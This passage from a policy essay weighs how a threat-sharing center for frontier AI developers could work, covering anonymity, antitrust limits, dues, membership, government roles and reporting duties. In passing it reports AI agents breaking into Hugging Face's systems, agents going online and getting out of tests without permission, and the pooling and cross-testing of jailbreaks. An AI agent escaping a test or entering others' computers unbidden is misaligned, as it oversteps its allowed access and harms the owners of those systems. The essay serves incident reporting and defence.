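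A developer that reports an incident may also be to blame for it. A bank that reports a phishing e-mail gives its customers little reason to sue, but a developer that reports a break-in by its own agent may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit against it. OpenAI received a subpoena after the Hugging Face break-in. In the earlier example of firms with reports to share, each report was worth 10 to every other member, so each of six firms would gain 50 from the other five. If sending a report of this kind cost a firm more than 50, the members would be better off not sharing such reports, however well they policed the agreement.

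ISACs usually protect members from embarrassment by keeping their reports anonymous, but anonymity works badly in a group this small. With six members, each can rule itself out and has at least a one in five chance of guessing the source of a report. If the report concerns a feature that only two of the other five offer, the chance rises to one in two. Two members who confer can narrow the source to four before considering the report's contents. By comparison, a blind guess at FS-ISAC has about a one in 5,000 chance of being right.

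Staff can avoid part of this by turning one member's report into a question for every member. If one developer says that its agents reached the internet during a contractor's test, the staff could ask all six whether theirs did. The replies would show how common the problem was, and the staff wouldn't have to share an account of the original incident. NERC did something similar after the SolarWinds break-in, but it can require utilities to answer, whereas a voluntary center would depend on members' willingness to admit problems.

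The developers' constant dealings with each other may also encourage cooperation less than they seem to, because a company that expects the race for the most capable AI to be over in a few years has less future cooperation to protect. OpenAI's charter, as Felstead quotes it, expresses concern about this kind of pressure, with the last stage of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

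### What antitrust law permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Agreeing to delay a product therefore carries much more legal risk than sharing a warning, even if the same executives discuss both at the same meeting and for the same reason.

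Antitrust agencies have long been relaxed about the sharing of security warnings. In 2000 the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge the Electric Power Research Institute's plan to exchange information about computer attacks, including real-time data, according to Next TV's *DOJ*. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further, saying in a joint statement that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Braverman, 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*).

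The agencies reasoned that threat information is usually technical and limited in scope, unlike prices, output or business plans, according to Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*. But the statement gave companies no safe harbor or protection from liability, as Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out, so a private plaintiff could still sue. The 2015 Act later created an antitrust exemption, which lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

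Companies have less guidance on cooperation outside cybersecurity. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. In July 2026 they were still working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and the FTC had asked the public whether topics such as information sharing needed more guidance.

In September 2026 a dispute about slowing AI development made the subject much more contentious. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in an essay to cooperate on a slower pace. He wanted the government to mediate or at least permit talks between developers, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman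 replied that the company did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favorably that day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the executives' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. In a longer version of the same article, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to a collective decision to slow down, but not to each company deciding to do so on its own.

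The suit, as the Associated Press describes it, bears on what a center's members could tell one another about their own models, but it does not involve warnings about hackers or jailbreaks. The examples below are invented, and a court would look at the details.

| Kind of information | Lower antitrust risk | Higher antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on developers | Sharing the address from which somebody tried to steal a model | Agreeing to drop the cloud company whose mistake let the thief in |
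| Misuse by customers | Describing how to recognize users who are building malware | Agreeing to refuse service to a particular customer |
| Common weaknesses | Sharing a jailbreak so that others can test for it | Agreeing to withdraw a popular feature until spring |
| Harmful behavior by own models | Explaining how an agent got out of a test | Offering to hold back a model until March if a rival does the same |

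Each item in the right-hand column is a joint business decision. FS-ISAC already bans boycotts and requires each bank to decide for itself what a warning means. An AI center could adopt the same rules, though they would rule out some measures that might make people safer. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but warns that courts could readily see it as a limit on output.

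The left-hand column is also somewhat uncertain. The 2015 Act covers threats to computer security, so it may well not cover an account of how a chatbot user tried to make a pathogen. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, says that existing safe harbors do not necessarily protect companies that share information about attacks such as data poisoning. It calls on the Department of Homeland Security to create one that does. But the department does not enforce antitrust law, so firm protection would probably have to come from Congress. Felstead sees some merit in the view that the Act already covers relevant research shared between developers, but recommends adding AI to it explicitly.

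Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, in what he described as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The following month, the administration described the companies' request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

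In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Because the question was about slowing releases, their answers are weak evidence of their views on threat sharing. Agency guidance would suit a center well, though. Its founders could describe their rules to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Felstead calls this route more onerous than general guidance, but a center would need to do it only once. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that developers have more room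 for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Developers that want a center would therefore be better off keeping it separate from any talks about the pace of AI development. If a single request covered both, the suspicion that a slowdown attracts would extend to the routine exchange of warnings.

### Money and members

Voluntary dues would be enough at first. A center with E-ISAC's 2026 budget of $45.2 million would cost six developers about $7.5 million each, which is many times what they pay the Frontier Model Forum but still small for companies of their size. Relying on dues might make staff hesitate to press a member that had stopped reporting, since each member would supply a sixth of the budget on average.

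A levy would remove that threat and also reach developers that have not joined the Forum, such as SpaceXAI. But Congress would have to pass a law, choose a collector and find a fair measure of size. For electricity, the obvious measure is the power each utility delivers. For AI, it could be the computing power used for training, which companies may want to keep secret, or revenue, which for Amazon or Microsoft comes mostly from other businesses. As in electricity, the levy would not make anyone report.

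Membership is a harder choice. A small group is better for candor, and only a few companies have the most serious incidents, but it leaves out victims such as Hugging Face. The Shared AI Findings Exchange has wide backing but lacks the leading developers. *AI Integrity* proposes something in between, an AI-ISAC of five developers, four data center operators and several national security agencies.

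A center could separate the right to send reports from the right to read them. Any company could submit evidence of an attack, and staff would pass it to the members best able to act. Hugging Face could then have sent its evidence without joining the center or seeing the developers' secrets.

Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so they would have few reports of misuse to share. They also cannot recall a model after somebody finds a jailbreak, so they would benefit most from hearing about common weaknesses before they release it. Everyone else would benefit too, because a person looking for dangerous instructions will use whichever model provides them.

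The same argument applies to Chinese developers, but the objections are stronger. All six companies in the Forum are American, and three of them have reportedly used it to detect copying by Chinese rivals. A list of the accounts involved would be worthless if the suspected companies received it, and developers would not want details of an attempted theft to reach a government they thought might be behind it. These objections don't apply to general lessons, such as OpenAI's account of how its training may have gone wrong. Developers can publish such lessons, as OpenAI did, and Chinese companies can read them without joining a center.

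### Officials and staff

The US government has information that developers cannot get elsewhere. OpenAI made this point in a blueprint for federal regulation, citing classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and other weapons. Hersman notes that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also wants the government to share national security intelligence with developers. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would exchange information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

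Having officials supply intelligence is different from having them read members' first, uncertain reports. Carriers withheld such reports from their government-hosted center, and AI developers have their own reason for caution. After the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, a developer would have to consider whether describing a jailbreak in front of officials could lead to the loss of a product. The Frontier Model Forum advises against sharing arrangements that automatically trigger a duty to report, arguing that companies would rationally respond by sharing less.

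A center could keep regulators out of its discussions and still benefit from classified data, as utilities do through CRISP. Developers would want that separation written into law, because one agency's promise does not bind another agency or a state attorney general.

Different reports need different work from the center's staff. The best arrangement would probably look something like this:

| Kind of information | First recipients | Role of officials | Job of the center's staff |
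|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on developers | Developers and the companies that run their data centers | Supply intelligence | Pass it on within hours |
| Misuse by customers | Companies that run chatbots | Supply intelligence | Share patterns and refuse raw lists of names |
| Common weaknesses | Developers whose models may be affected | Hear once developers have had time to respond | Test whether it works on several models |
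| Harmful behavior by own models | A small group, then the public | Receive a separate official report | Remove clues and ask every member to check |

Developers would have to check misuse reports before sharing them, because the center's staff could not judge a suspicious user without reading private conversations. In the earlier example, suppose the developer's reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent users and kept 90% of the dangerous ones on the list. The list would shrink to 810 dangerous users and about 100 innocent ones, so nearly 90% of the people on it would be dangerous. That might be accurate enough for another company to review those users' accounts, but it would still not justify closing them automatically.

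A center's staff could help most with weaknesses that several developers' models share. A developer that finds a jailbreak may not know whether it works on rivals' unreleased models, and rivals will not share those models. A neutral tester could try the jailbreak on all of them and tell each developer only its own result. But if the center waited until a jailbreak had worked on several models before reporting it, it might repeat the mistake of the pandemic volunteers, whose checks let through little new information. Staff should therefore tell developers about a serious jailbreak before testing is complete.

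The tests would also leave the center with a collection of jailbreaks and notes on which models each one works on. That collection would be worth stealing, and a court could order the center to hand it over. The staff should probably delete the details once members have dealt with a problem and keep only a record of who reported it and when.

### Should developers have to report?

The strongest objection to a voluntary center is that the companies cannot be trusted to use it. One expert who answered the Chamber of Commerce said that the major developers had already proven that they lacked incentives to prevent harm, and that the best policy was to regulate them in advance. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the September lawsuit, warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The slow disclosures by OpenAI and Google in 2026 lend these criticisms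 some support.

The Frontier Model Forum says that reporting and sharing serve different purposes, since sharing helps companies learn from one another before anything serious happens. It warns that if governments define incidents too broadly, officials will receive so many reports that they miss the important ones, and that if governments require reports too early, companies will send unreliable ones. It adds that requiring companies to report incidents does not give anyone the ability to respond to them.

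The Forum's members would bear the cost of a broad reporting duty, so they have a stake in this argument. It is persuasive about near misses, but experience in electricity suggests that precise definitions can also fail. Utilities reported no cybersecurity incidents for two years under NERC's old, narrow definition. An AI rule that applied only after proven, large-scale harm could also produce no reports.

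Harm to outsiders would be a better trigger for required reporting than the scale of the harm. Hugging Face and the owners of other affected systems had reason to want to know who had broken in, but they did not belong to any group that could have told them. A company whose model enters someone else's computers without permission could be required to send the owner and a designated agency a short notice promptly and a full analysis later. That would address the Forum's concern about early deadlines without letting a company wait until it fully understood the incident.

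A legal reporting deadline could still discourage developers from asking the center for help early. Suppose the law gives a developer three days to report after it becomes aware of an intrusion. On Monday its engineers suspect that an agent has gained access to another company's server, and on Friday they confirm it. If they ask the center on Monday whether anyone has seen something similar, an official could later use the message to argue that the three days began then. Their lawyers may well tell them to wait until Friday. Congress could prevent this by barring officials from using a message to the center as evidence of when the company knew. This rule would not protect the company from an investigation of the incident itself, because investigators could still obtain its logs.

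US officials are considering both approaches. A federal AI task force met on November 12, 2026 and discussed national standards that would cover developers' reporting of safety incidents and sharing of cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It had already set up a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. The task force has not adopted a rule, and Reuters, EconoTimes' source, gave no date for a decision.

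A duty triggered by harm to outsiders would have applied to OpenAI in July 2026, but probably not in late May, when its staff saw agents going online without permission. Only a voluntary channel was suited to sharing that earlier sign.
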